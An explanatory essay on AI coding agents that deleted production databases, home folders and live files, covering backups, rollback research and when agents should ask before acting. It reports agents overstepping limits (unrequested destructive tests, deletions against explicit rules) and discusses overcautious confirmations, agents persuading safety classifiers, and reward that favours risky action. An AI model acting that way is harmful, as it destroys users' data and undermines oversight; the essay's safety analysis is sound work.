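Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* that the default settings of Codex CLI would have prevented the accident. Its sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the agent's commands, blocks network access by default, so the agent could not have sent Railway the single deletion request. But if the staging task required access to Railway, the user would have had to allow it. That permission would have covered production as well as staging, so the token should have limited the agent to staging.

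Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blames both the agent and Railway. This seems fair. The agent chose to delete a volume without knowing what was on it. The token's scope allowed the deletion in production, and Railway's placement of the backups removed the usual way to recover. A tired employee with the same token could have caused the same loss. Railway has since added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

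### When the home folder goes

In July 2026, users of Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files far outside their projects. Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, lost nearly all the files on his Mac. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, he was testing Sol at OpenAI's invitation, in a mode that coordinates several subagents, and the deletion happened an hour and 21 minutes into the session.

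Willison (2026) quotes an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI. The deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review of its actions. The model tried to change `HOME`, the variable that contains the location of the user's home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The following two commands, invented for illustration, would do this:

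```
HOME=$(mktemp -d) npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and runs the project's tests with `HOME` set to it. But an assignment in front of a command applies only to that command, so on the second line `$HOME` again means the user's own folder, and the cleanup deletes it. The agent can avoid this by storing the new folder's name in `tmp`, running the tests with `HOME="$tmp"` and then deleting `"$tmp"`.

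Committing more often would have saved little here. Programmers usually keep their projects in the home folder, so deleting it also deletes each project's `.git`, along with OpenDev's shadow repository. Only commits that somebody had pushed to another machine would survive, and the seven steps described earlier do not include a push. Documents and photographs were probably never in git.

A sandbox that let the agent write only to the project folder would have protected almost everything else. Vaughan, in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), claims that every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox. Sottiaux says "most commonly", which leaves room for exceptions. Neither says how many people used full access without losing anything.

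The developer Bruno Lemos lost the production database of a side project. He posted a screenshot of a message in which Sol said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Vaughan reports that Lemos had not asked for the tests. Integration tests check that several parts of a program work together, and many begin by emptying the database so that every run starts from the same data, which is harmless on a test database. The data would have survived if the agent had not had access to the production password, or if the tests had been set to run only on databases with "test" in their names. Sottiaux's explanation about `HOME` does not cover this case.

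### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes, and promising more safeguards and a full explanation, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had already warned in the system card that the model could take destructive actions instead of asking.

Second-hand accounts of the August fixes to Codex agree that deletion commands now get a stricter check before they run. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion and that users can no longer switch on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also mentions additional reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour and an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`.

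The claim about training is the most interesting for this subject but has the weakest support. Daily News gives no references for it, and Renascence does not mention training. If the claim is right, OpenAI treated the accident as a failure of both the model and the harness.

Training against this mistake would need different environments from the shop example. A developer would have to put valuable files in the container's home folder and check at the end whether they survived. For an accident like Lemos's, the container would also need a fake production database that the agent could reach. A check on deletion commands would not help with that accident, because the command that emptied the database was probably the usual one for running the tests.

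Users have reported similar accidents with other models, including later ones. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger claims that GPT-6 Sol wrecked a server it had only been asked to restart, costing more than $10,000. This report is unconfirmed and does not show how often the newer model causes such accidents, but a model that behaves better on average can still cause them.

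### Accidents during cleanup

Grigorev's agent was deleting duplicates, and Codex was apparently removing a temporary folder. Two later accidents with Claude also happened during cleanup.

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to remove the files agents leave in `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including the home folder. The script correctly identified them, but the test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the target. It still contained the home folder, so the cleanup began deleting it. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but recovered most of his data from git, session logs and other sources. Anthropic's harness had switched to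 an older model during the task, and the article suggests that this contributed. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the newer model to find out.

The other case, from September, is worse for anyone who relies on git. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told an agent to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the original files alone. But one of the copies contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, and these pointed to the live files. When the agent cleaned out the copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed git's stored objects. The index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

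Working on a copy was the right idea, and checking for junctions before deleting the copy would have prevented the loss. With a remote copy of the repository, at least the committed files would have been recoverable.

These agents were all trying to remove what they had created, and each removed something else as well. OpenAI's training on reverting changes in repositories might also make an agent more careful with cloud resources and temporary folders, but no published test shows this. An agent might learn to compare two versions of a file without learning to check who created a database before deleting it.

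### What the agents' explanations are worth

Crane's post is famous partly because he published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution because part of the account comes from the chatbot.

This text is weak evidence of a motive, like the Antigravity agent's account of its `git checkout`. When the agent wrote it, its input presumably contained the record of its actions, the rules it had received and a question from an upset user. A model is likely to answer such a question by listing the broken rules and accepting the blame, whatever led it to delete the volume. The word "mistakenly" in the message to Lemos and OpenAI's description of the `HOME` accident as an "honest mistake" are also weak evidence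 of motive.

The session log could show whether the PocketOS agent requested any information about the volume before deleting it, but not why the model took the risk.

Reporting the damage quickly has practical value, even if the apology means little. The agent in the Supabase case stopped within minutes and told the owner what had happened. Grigorev had to find out for himself that the course platform was down, and the agent did not confirm that the database was gone until he asked.

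### Would anything else have stopped them?

Restricting access, asking for approval and keeping backups out of the agent's reach do not depend on the model's judgment the way its git habits do. Each would have worked better in some cases than in others.

| Accident | With less access | With a request for approval | With a recent backup out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | A read-only account could not have emptied the tables | Easy to miss, because the command is called `diff` | Most records back, after some work |
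| Grigorev | Hard to arrange in a shared setup | Grigorev knew about the command and let it run | Probably hours offline instead of a day |
| PocketOS | A token for domains alone could not have deleted the volume | Likely to help if the request named the production database | Recent bookings back without waiting for Railway |
| Shumer's Mac | A sandbox would have protected files outside the project | Helpful if the request showed which folder `$HOME` meant | Files back as of the last backup |
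| Lemos | The tests could not have connected to production | Easy to miss if the request showed only the test command | Data back as of the last backup |

Approval is the least reliable of these measures because people usually see the command and not its effect. A request to run `prisma migrate diff` sounds harmless, even if the command would empty the 22 tables of the production database. The harness would have to parse Prisma's options to display that effect in the request.

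Restricting access would have stopped most of these accidents without anyone having to understand the agent's mistake. Grigorev's case is harder because the agent needed permission to delete the duplicates, and the originals were in the same AWS account. If the two projects had been in separate accounts, Grigorev could have given the agent permission to delete one and not the other. Before the first command ran, Claude Code had recommended keeping the projects separate.

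## What takes the place of a commit for databases, deployments and infrastructure?

Databases, deployments and cloud resources have their own methods for restoring an earlier state. Each method covers only part of what an agent can change, and most work only if someone set them up beforehand.

### Databases

Databases have a command called `COMMIT`, but it does almost the opposite of git's. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all. Until the agent runs `COMMIT`, it can discard the whole group with `ROLLBACK`, and afterwards it can't. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this also works for changes to a table's structure, so the online shop would have kept its phone numbers if the agent had run this:

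```
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
-- run the checks here
ROLLBACK;
```

In MySQL, `ALTER TABLE` commits immediately, so the last line would restore nothing. In PostgreSQL, the command locks the table until the transaction ends, so in a busy shop the checks must finish within seconds. A transaction also belongs to a single connection. If an agent runs `psql -c "BEGIN"` and then `psql -c "ALTER TABLE ..."` as two shell commands, it opens two connections, and the second command takes effect permanently.

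Restoring a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole database at one moment, can undo a change after `COMMIT`, but it also discards everything written since the snapshot. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss. PostgreSQL writes each change to a log, which can be archived continuously. An administrator can then restore an older copy of the database and replay the log up to a chosen moment.

Suppose the shop takes two orders a minute and has a snapshot from 12:00. The agent drops the `phone` column at 12:40, and somebody notices at 13:10.

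| Recovery | 80 orders from 12:00 to 12:40 | 60 orders from 12:40 to 13:10 | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the column again | Kept | Kept | None |
| Restore the snapshot | Lost | Lost | As of 12:00 |
| Replay the log to just before 12:40 | Kept | Lost | As of 12:40 |
| Replay the log on a second server and copy only the column back | Kept | Kept | As of 12:40 |

The log also contains the 60 later orders, but replaying them means replaying the faulty change first, because PostgreSQL can't skip a transaction in the middle. The last method avoids this by leaving the live database in place. It is like reversing only the agent's diff, and it is easy here because nobody could write to the missing column after 12:40. Before either of the other two restores, the administrator should save the database as it stands at 13:10, so that somebody can still recover the later orders by hand.

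If the agent had deleted the whole server, recovery would also depend on when the log was last copied to other storage. Amazon's database service RDS uploads the log every five minutes, so up to about ten orders could be missing.

To stop the replay in the right place, the administrator needs to know when the fault happened. A harness that records each command with its time can supply this. PostgreSQL can also mark the place in advance:

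```
SELECT pg_create_restore_point('before_agent_1');
```

This marker is the closest equivalent to the private reference `refs/agent/before-1`, and creating it uses almost no resources. But it only adds a name to the log, so restoring the database also requires an earlier copy and an unbroken archive of the log since that copy. By default, only a superuser can create the marker. An agent should not have that much power, so it is better for the harness to create it.

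A cautious migration can make most of this unnecessary by adding the new structure before it removes the old one. Suppose the shop wants to replace `phone` with separate columns for mobile and landline numbers:

1. Add the two new columns.
2. Change the code to write every number to both the old and the new columns.
3. Copy the existing numbers into the new columns.
4. Change the code to read from the new columns.
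5. After a few weeks, stop writing to the old column and drop it.

Until step 5, the shop can go back by deploying the previous version of its code, because the old column is still complete. If the agent only needs to remove a column that looks unused, it can first rename the column to `phone_unused`. The delivery company's export would fail the next morning, but one command would bring back all 40,000 numbers.

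### Deployments

Going back to an earlier release of a program is usually quick if the old release is still available. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, keeps the descriptions of ten old releases by default. The command `kubectl rollout undo deployment/shop` goes back to the previous one. This restores the program's version and the settings in its description, but not the database or any settings the program reads from elsewhere.

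After a deployment is undone, the old program has to work with any data the new one wrote. If the new release stores prices in cents and the old one reads them as euros, undoing the deployment could make every product a hundred times as expensive.

A gradual rollout limits how many people a fault reaches. If the shop sends 5% of its visitors to a new release, a bug that spoils every order there will affect about three of the 60 orders placed in half an hour. But both releases normally share one database, so a migration that drops a column affects all visitors, even if only 5% of them use the new release.

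A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new deployment. Turning the flag off brings back the old behaviour within seconds, as long as the old code is still there. An agent that deletes "dead" code behind a flag may be removing the code needed to switch back. Turning the flag off also doesn't repair records the new code has already written.

### Infrastructure

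Most of the safeguards for cloud resources prevent a deletion instead of reversing it.

| Safeguard | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | Lists the changes before Terraform makes them | Anything a reader overlooks |
| An older copy of the state file | Restores Terraform's list of resources, but not the resources | – |
| `prevent_destroy` in the configuration | Makes Terraform reject a plan that deletes the resource | Removing the resource's whole entry from the configuration |
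| Deletion protection at the cloud provider | Makes the provider refuse the request, whichever tool sent it | An account that may switch the protection off |
| Delayed deletion | Lets the owner cancel the deletion during a waiting period | An option that skips the wait; data that an agent overwrites |

A saved Terraform plan is more useful. `terraform plan -out=shop.tfplan` writes the plan to a file, and `terraform apply shop.tfplan` then makes exactly those changes, or stops if Terraform's state has changed in the meantime. A team can let the agent write plans without giving it the credentials to apply them. The team can also convert the file to JSON and have a script reject any plan that includes a deletion. The script would also catch replacements, in which Terraform deletes a resource and creates a new, empty one because somebody changed a setting.

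Delayed deletion is the closest equivalent to the reflog, because the resource can no longer be used but can still be recovered for a while. Amazon waits 30 days by default before it deletes an encryption key, and the owner can shorten this to seven. Its service for storing passwords also waits 30 days by default, but an agent can skip the wait with `--force-delete-without-recovery`.

### When a backup counts as a recovery point

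A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't delete it. PocketOS's backups didn't meet this condition because they were on the volume that was deleted. A team can check a backup by listing everything the agent's credential can delete and making sure the backup isn't on the list. A copy in a separate cloud account normally won't be. Amazon's file storage can also lock a copy until a set date, and in the strictest mode even the account's administrator can't delete it before then.

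A replica, a second server that copies every change from the first, protects against a broken disk but can't take the place of a commit, because it would repeat the agent's `DROP COLUMN` within seconds.

Teams also need to restore a backup now and then to find out whether it works. The backup program may have been writing empty files for months, or the only encryption key may have been on the deleted server. Even a good backup can take too long to restore. At 100 megabytes per second, copying 500 gigabytes takes about 83 minutes, and replaying the log takes more time. A useful test restores the backup to a separate server, checks that recent orders are there, and times the whole process.

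### What no rollback reverses

Restoring the 12:00 snapshot would remove 140 orders from the shop's database, but the customers would still have paid for them and received confirmation emails. The warehouse might already have packed some of the parcels. The shop's records would also contradict the payment company's.

A restore can't take back a sent message or a payment. If an agent has published a customer's address, the shop can take down the page, but people who read the address may still remember it. Other systems may also act on bad data before anybody corrects it. If the agent had cut all prices to a tenth at 12:40, restoring the price column would still leave 60 orders at the wrong price.

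The shop can then only make up for the first action with another, called a compensating action, such as a refund. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed building long operations from steps that each have a compensating action, and called such an operation a saga. For example, if a program booking a trip has booked the flight but can't book the hotel, it cancels the flight.

Compensation rarely restores the earlier situation exactly. A refund can take days, the payment company may keep its fee, and the customer may owe the bank an overdraft fee in the meantime. A second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. A leaked password is easier to fix because its owner can replace it, although someone may already have used it.

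The compensating action can also go wrong. If an agent sends a refund, receives no answer and tries again, it may refund the customer twice. To prevent this, payment companies often let the sender attach an identifier that marks a retry as the same request. The agent also needs a record of the data from before the change, because it can't restore a price that it overwrote without saving. Even with a record, restoring the old price would erase any correction an employee has since made by hand.

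### Systems that try to undo an agent's actions

Several research groups built more general undo systems for agents in 2026. They differ most in how they treat actions that affect anything outside the agent's own machine.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a program that covers only files. It gives each attempt at a task its own view of a folder and copies a file when the attempt first changes it. The first attempt to succeed can commit its changes to the original folder, which invalidates the others. BranchFS covers every file in the folder, including ignored ones such as `.env`, which many shadow repositories omit. But discarding an attempt doesn't undo actions such as sending an email. Wang and Zheng propose delaying such actions until the commit, but their prototype doesn't do this. They also propose, but have not built, a new Linux system call to manage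 the programs each attempt starts.

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) saves running programs as well as files. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took 50 command-line tasks that the agent had solved without interruption. They interrupted each task once and restored the agent's conversation and files, but not its running programs. With a live model, the agent then solved only 34% of the tasks. A later step may depend on a server that the agent started earlier, and restoring files doesn't restart that server. Saving everything after each step would be slow, so Crab monitors what each step changes in the operating system to decide whether a checkpoint is needed. Up to 87% of steps needed no checkpoint.

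Crab's checkpoints don't reverse anything outside the machine. *Safe to Resume?*, a separate study of rollback systems, groups Crab with systems that don't recover external state. A restored agent could therefore repeat a payment it has no record of making. However, *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports that Crab returns stored responses so that the agent doesn't repeat finished actions.

*ACRFence* (2026) describes a stricter version of this idea. ACRFence logs every irreversible request. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as the time. If a payment has the same amount and recipient as a logged one, the agent gets the recorded answer and no money moves. If the recipient is different, ACRFence blocks the payment until the agent explicitly starts a new branch.

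#### Delaying or compensating for outside actions

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy and holds messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox until the end of the task. It then checks them all together and either releases them or discards everything. This catches combinations of actions that look harmless individually, such as reading a log that contains a password, summarizing it and posting the summary in a chat. Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only keep a record for a later audit or compensation.

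Delaying an action works badly when the agent needs its result before it can continue. For example, an agent that has to install a program on a new server can't wait until the end of the task to create the server.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always did something harmful. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while strategies modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon tracks, so it would probably do less well on workflows with unfamiliar risks.

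They also compared Cordon's rollback with git in five scripted accidents, each repeated three times. After `git restore` or `git reset`, a median of 73 differences remained, and the agent could not continue its work in any of the 15 trials. When `git clean` was added, the agent could continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because git had not restored the files' permissions. With Cordon's rollback, the agent could continue in all 15.

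*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses compensation instead. It saves the agent's files and running programs in a local checkpoint, and sends the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy that records how to undo them. For a database, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction that changes them, so the change can't be saved without the old values, or the old values without the change. A rollback restores the checkpoint and then runs the recorded compensating actions. If an agent has cleaned up a database and written a report about it, the rollback reverts both the database and the report.

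This design fits coding agents best of the three, because an agent sees real results while it works and can still undo its changes. But it depends on the service offering a suitable undo operation, and on every change going through the proxy. A migration that the agent runs directly from the shell would bypass the proxy. Planarian also could not unsend an email.

#### Refusing an unsafe rollback

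Restoring a checkpoint is sometimes a mistake. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that arranges a meeting. The agent first looks up three people's calendars and suggests times, then picks a time and sends invitations. If the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar, a harness could easily restore that step's checkpoint and run it again. But the new suggestions might not include the time in the invitations, and three people would still be expecting a meeting then.

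DART saves the state of the agent's workflow at checkpoints. Before restoring one, it checks whether a later step has already used the result, and whether the rollback would go back past an action that people have marked as irreversible. If no checkpoint is acceptable, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as always safe, but in this example it could send a second set of invitations.

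The tests of DART included filling in a scheduling form. When a failure came after other work had been committed, a version built on LangGraph, a popular agent framework, never reached a correct result by restoring a checkpoint. DART succeeded after repeating one action, compared with about 25 for a full rerun. Across all domains, it allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and an audit found no mistakes in either group. Because only 35 were allowed, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 8%. People also have to define the steps and mark the irreversible actions beforehand.

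*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the question. In its example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorizes a payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay twice.

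The solution keeps a log of authorizations that the agent can't change and a restore doesn't erase. When the agent wants to restore a checkpoint, start a branch or merge two, a checker works out every permitted way to finish the task from there. It also checks that every result the school still requires remains possible. If no safe way remains, the checker rejects the request and returns a proof.

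Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But the checker needs a finite list of the relevant tool calls in advance, and the harness has to reject any call that doesn't match. A purchasing process can meet this condition, but a coding agent with a shell can't easily do so because it can run almost any command.

#### What the tests cost

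| System | What it can restore | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Files | File operations on one computer, without an agent | About 0.3 ms per branch; reading at 19% of normal speed, or 82% in a faster mode |
| Crab | Files and running programs | Command-line and code-repair tasks with one crash each; all recovered | At most 1.9% more time than without a crash |
| Cordon | Files and some settings | 45 risky workflows and 15 rollbacks | 23% more time if a person approves every risky action |
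| Planarian | Files, running programs and supported outside changes | Coding, administration, databases, personal assistance and games | 1–3% more time in administration tasks |
| DART | The agent's workflow state | 47 recoveries after deliberate failures | Human review of the steps beforehand |
| Zheng and colleagues' checker | Nothing itself; it approves or rejects a restore | Formal proofs and 19 tests of the checker | 0.11 to 53.47 ms per accepted check |

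The computing overhead is small compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. BranchFS's slower reads could still matter in a project with very large files.

Most of Cordon's extra time came from waiting for human approval, and without that wait its runs were faster than the unprotected agent's. It asked for approval 45 times in 45 workflows. The workflows were all designed to be risky, so Cordon should ask less often in ordinary work, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often.

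## Does being able to undo justify acting without asking?

Suppose a coding agent is restructuring a project overnight and is about to delete a folder of old scripts. It can ask and wait until the user wakes up, or it can delete the folder and restore it if the user objects.

One view is that an agent needs no permission for an action it can undo, because a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to reverse it. Constant questions slow agents down, and people who get too many of them start approving without reading. The opposing view is that undo often restores only part of what was there. An agent used to acting freely in a git repository may behave the same way with a production database, which git can't restore.

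### When is a question worth its cost?

The rule for when a snapshot is worthwhile also works for questions. Let p now be the chance that the action is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the user would catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time, undoing a mistake takes 10 minutes, and losing the work for good costs 40 hours. These figures are only illustrative. If undo fails with probability f, the expected loss in minutes is

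L = (1 − f) × 10 + f × 2,400

The agent should ask if its chance of error is above 2/L.

| How often undo fails | Expected loss from a mistake | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 12 minutes | 16% |
| 1 time in 100 | 34 minutes | 5.9% |
| 1 time in 20 | 130 minutes | 1.5% |
| Always | 40 hours | 0.08% |

An agent with a 3% chance of being wrong should act without asking if undo fails one time in 100, but should ask if undo fails one time in 20. The break-even point is the chance of being wrong at which acting and asking are equally good. If asking were twice as burdensome, that point would only double, but going from a perfect undo to one that fails one time in 20 divides it by 13. The decision therefore depends most on the estimate of whether undo will work, which the agent often makes itself.

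That estimate has to cover cases where the agent has made a mistake, and undo may work less well in those cases than in general. The same false belief can cause both the mistake and the failed undo, as when the PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

As a third option, the agent can save first. A snapshot that includes the old scripts takes a few seconds and moves the decision from the bottom of the table to near the top. This is especially useful overnight. If asking means waiting eight hours, it is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 20%, even if the mistake would destroy 40 hours of work. The agent could also work on something else and leave the deletion until the end.

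### Do people read the questions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number of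 blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers usually are. Anthropic also published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the outcome.

If a user catches a mistake with probability d, asking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

With d at 13.6%, the break-even chance of error rises from 1.5% to about 11% for an undo that fails one time in 20, and from 0.08% to 0.6% if the work is lost for good. If a ten-minute undo always works, asking is never worthwhile. Even an agent that was certain to be wrong would save the user only 1.4 minutes on average by asking, and the question would take two minutes. A user who clicks "approve" without reading spends only seconds. But if needless questions make people less attentive, each one also makes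 the next important question less useful.

This favours letting agents make reversible edits without asking, even for someone who worries mainly about irreversible damage, because users can then give their attention to the dangerous commands. People do examine some requests more closely, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about the program's design rather than its safety, but reading one plan may still be a better use of two minutes than approving 30 commands.

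Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when his work affects other teams.

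### How does undo fail?

The experiments in *Can You Undo It?* show several ways in which an apparently successful undo can lose work:

- An agent makes a commit, and a colleague adds another on top. The agent then runs a soft reset to `HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back without changing the files. This takes the colleague's commit off the branch and leaves the agent's in place.
- An agent commits while a merge is in progress and then undoes the commit with a soft reset. The files, staging area and branch return to their earlier state, but git's record that a merge was in progress does not.
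- An agent creates a database table, and somebody adds a row to it. Dropping the table makes the database look exactly as it did before the agent started, but the new row is gone.

A check that compared the final database with the original would count the third undo as a success. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary work and can't be used to set a value for f.

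People also disagree about what counts as restorable. *Can You Undo It?* counts a change as exactly restorable only if somebody recorded the whole earlier state, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. With help from AI, the researchers classified 536 tools that agents can call. They labelled 203 as changing something, and only 31 of those as exactly restorable. One of the researchers then reviewed 150 tools, including all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and put only two in the restorable class.

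If the people who wrote the definitions can't agree on them, an agent in the middle of a task may not do better. Agents also fail to use what they know. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that models recognized risks correctly in more than 98% of tests when asked about them in general terms, but avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% when acting as agents. A separate checker reduced risky actions by 55.3%. The tests covered knowledge of risks in general rather than knowledge of what an agent can undo. They are from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

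An agent can also trust a worthless copy. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates real accidents and tests current agents on them. In one accident, the danger came from placeholders that passed the user's own check. Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both deleted files in every session with this danger, but lost none in matched sessions without it. A backup file with the right name and checksum but no useful content could mislead an agent in the same way.

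### What developers prescribe

For agents that operate a computer, OpenAI combines its own rules for high-risk actions with a confirmation policy that each application's developer can adjust. OpenAI tests whether its models follow these policies.

| Type of action | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
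| General confirmation | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The models do almost perfectly on payments and important messages, which are easy to recognize. On general confirmation, they fail six to nine of every 100 tests, depending on the model. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models failed to ask or asked when they shouldn't have. Failing to ask could waste 40 hours, while asking needlessly could waste two minutes, so the score alone can't show how safe a model is.

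OpenAI also treats asking too many questions as a fault. The GPT-5.4 card includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests of deceptive behaviour in ChatGPT. This gives developers a reason to train against needless questions, although "deceptive" seems the wrong word for a model that is only overcautious.

According to *Executing Actions with Care*, a third-party copy of part of Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code, the model may freely take local, reversible actions such as editing files. It should check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. The stated reason is that "the cost of pausing to confirm is low". A pause is minor compared with losing 40 hours of work, but it can cause a long delay if the user is asleep.

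In Claude Code's auto mode, file edits inside the project skip the classifier because, according to Anthropic, users can review them through version control. This works well for committed files, but not when an edit overwrites uncommitted work. Claude Code's own checkpoints cover most of those cases.

Shell commands go to the classifier, which originally saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removed tool output, so the classifier could not see whether a hard reset would discard anything. In a test of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

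Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier the current git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`. This is a good way to estimate the loss, because it replaces the agent's belief about the working tree with the tree's actual state. It would help less with `git clean -fdx`, which deletes ignored files such as `.env` that `git status` normally omits. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to production infrastructure.

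*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a stricter rule for permanent deletions that applies regardless of any earlier backup. An agent therefore can't get past the rule by making a useless copy, but the agent would also ask about deletions that a good backup has made practically harmless.

The policy in *Can You Undo It?* lets an agent change something without asking if it can be restored, for example from a backup, as long as the agent tells the user afterwards. The agent must never take an irreversible action on its own. In 1,209 harmless recorded runs, agents following this policy would have asked 1,904 questions. Letting the agent save a private file instead of asking removed only one of those questions, plus 14 from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. Few of the recorded actions were file edits, so this option would probably remove more questions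 for coding agents.

### Could a safety net make an agent bolder?

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy recovery creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else suffers the consequences. Developers who know they can reverse mistakes may let agents guess more often. The user still loses time whenever an agent guesses wrong, even if the data comes back.

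This argument is about developers, and Anthropic's rule for project edits shows that recoverability does influence them. The extra freedom seems justified in that case. It is harder to tell whether the agent itself would take more risks if it could reverse every mistake during training.

Training could teach an agent to try risky changes without checking first. Suppose the agent saves a snapshot, tries a risky change and restores the files if the change fails. If the reward depends only on the final state, this attempt scores as well as checking first and making no mistake. If checking takes more steps and the developer penalizes long rollouts, trying first scores better. The agent may then learn to try first in general, including when it runs a database migration. It might even commit the migration file beforehand, but that would protect only the file, not the data.

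Training an agent to keep its work undoable could also make it more likely to ask. An agent that has learned to check whether it can undo each risky step might notice that it can't undo a change to a database, and ask before making it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to protect users' work even when the prompt doesn't tell it to be careful, but comparing it with GPT-5.5 can't settle the question because OpenAI changed too much else between the two models.

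*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that every rollback should permanently lower an agent's trust score, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. A developer could similarly subtract a little reward during training for damage the agent caused, even if the agent repaired it. The penalty would have to be smaller than the reward for the repair, or the agent might get more reward by leaving the damage unrepaired.

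No published experiment appears to have measured how adding or removing backups changes an agent's willingness to take risks. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AURA-Eval*. They stopped recorded agent sessions just before a critical decision, changed one feature of the situation at a time, and let 20 models choose the next action. One of the six features was reversibility. For example, they could replace a tool that moves files to a recycle bin with one that deletes them permanently.

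Shang and colleagues report how often safe choices became unsafe when they changed two other features, but give no such figure for reversibility. When they removed the chance for somebody to review the action, 45 of 86 previously safe choices (52.3%) became unsafe. When they increased the number of people or files affected, 14 of 78 did (17.9%). The oversight result suggests that models are careful partly because someone can check their actions. In one example, though, the user had also approved the action in advance and then become unavailable, so the models may simply have been following instructions.

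A direct test could use the online shop, where an agent wants to drop the `phone` column from the production database. The researchers would train two copies of one model, one with rewards for saving and restoring files in git and the other on ordinary tasks alone. Both would face four versions of the situation:

| Version | What protects the phone numbers | Sensible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Ask |
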